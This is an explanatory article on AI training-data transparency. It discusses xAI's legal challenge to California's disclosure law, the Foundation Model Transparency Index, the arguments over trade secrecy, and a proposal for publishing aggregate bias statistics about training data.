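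Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn the law. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November. The outcome could affect other transparency laws because, as Lawfare notes, the judges may have to decide how strictly courts should examine laws that make companies disclose information.

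### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index is a voluntary counterpart to these laws. Researchers score companies out of 100 for what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, the average score fell from 58 to 40. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers made several criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become less open. Meta released no technical report for its main Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

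IBM scored 95 on the index, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The index mainly helps auditors decide which developers to approach, since even a high score is no substitute for the training text.

### Reasons for secrecy

In its lawsuit, xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument has some merit, because choosing and cleaning data is expensive, and a rival who knew which sources worked best could skip much of the experimentation. The company also argues that the law violates its constitutional right to free speech by forcing it to publish information.

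CAIDP supports the law, and its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that much of the training data came from other people. The page also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply, which makes it harder to believe that publishing a summary would ruin a company. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argues that the public needs this information because a few large companies control what people know about systems they increasingly depend on.

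A company can have a legitimate secret in how it selected and combined public documents, even if other people wrote them. But a high-level summary of the data reveals little of that secret. Developers may have other reasons for not disclosing their data, such as the risk of copyright lawsuits or the personal information in scraped pages. These are good reasons not to put the full text online, but they don't justify withholding statistics about it.

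A developer could publish how often each of 200 occupations appears with male and female words, the average sentiment of sentences about each country, and the share of mentions of each group that its filters removed. It could report the same figures for its post-training examples. These figures would not reveal individual documents, and a competitor would learn very little from them about the training recipe. The OLMo 3 study found that such counts don't always explain a model's behaviour, but they would let outsiders check whether a gap in how a model treats Denmark and Syria was already in the training text. Neither the EU's template nor California's law requires developers to publish them.
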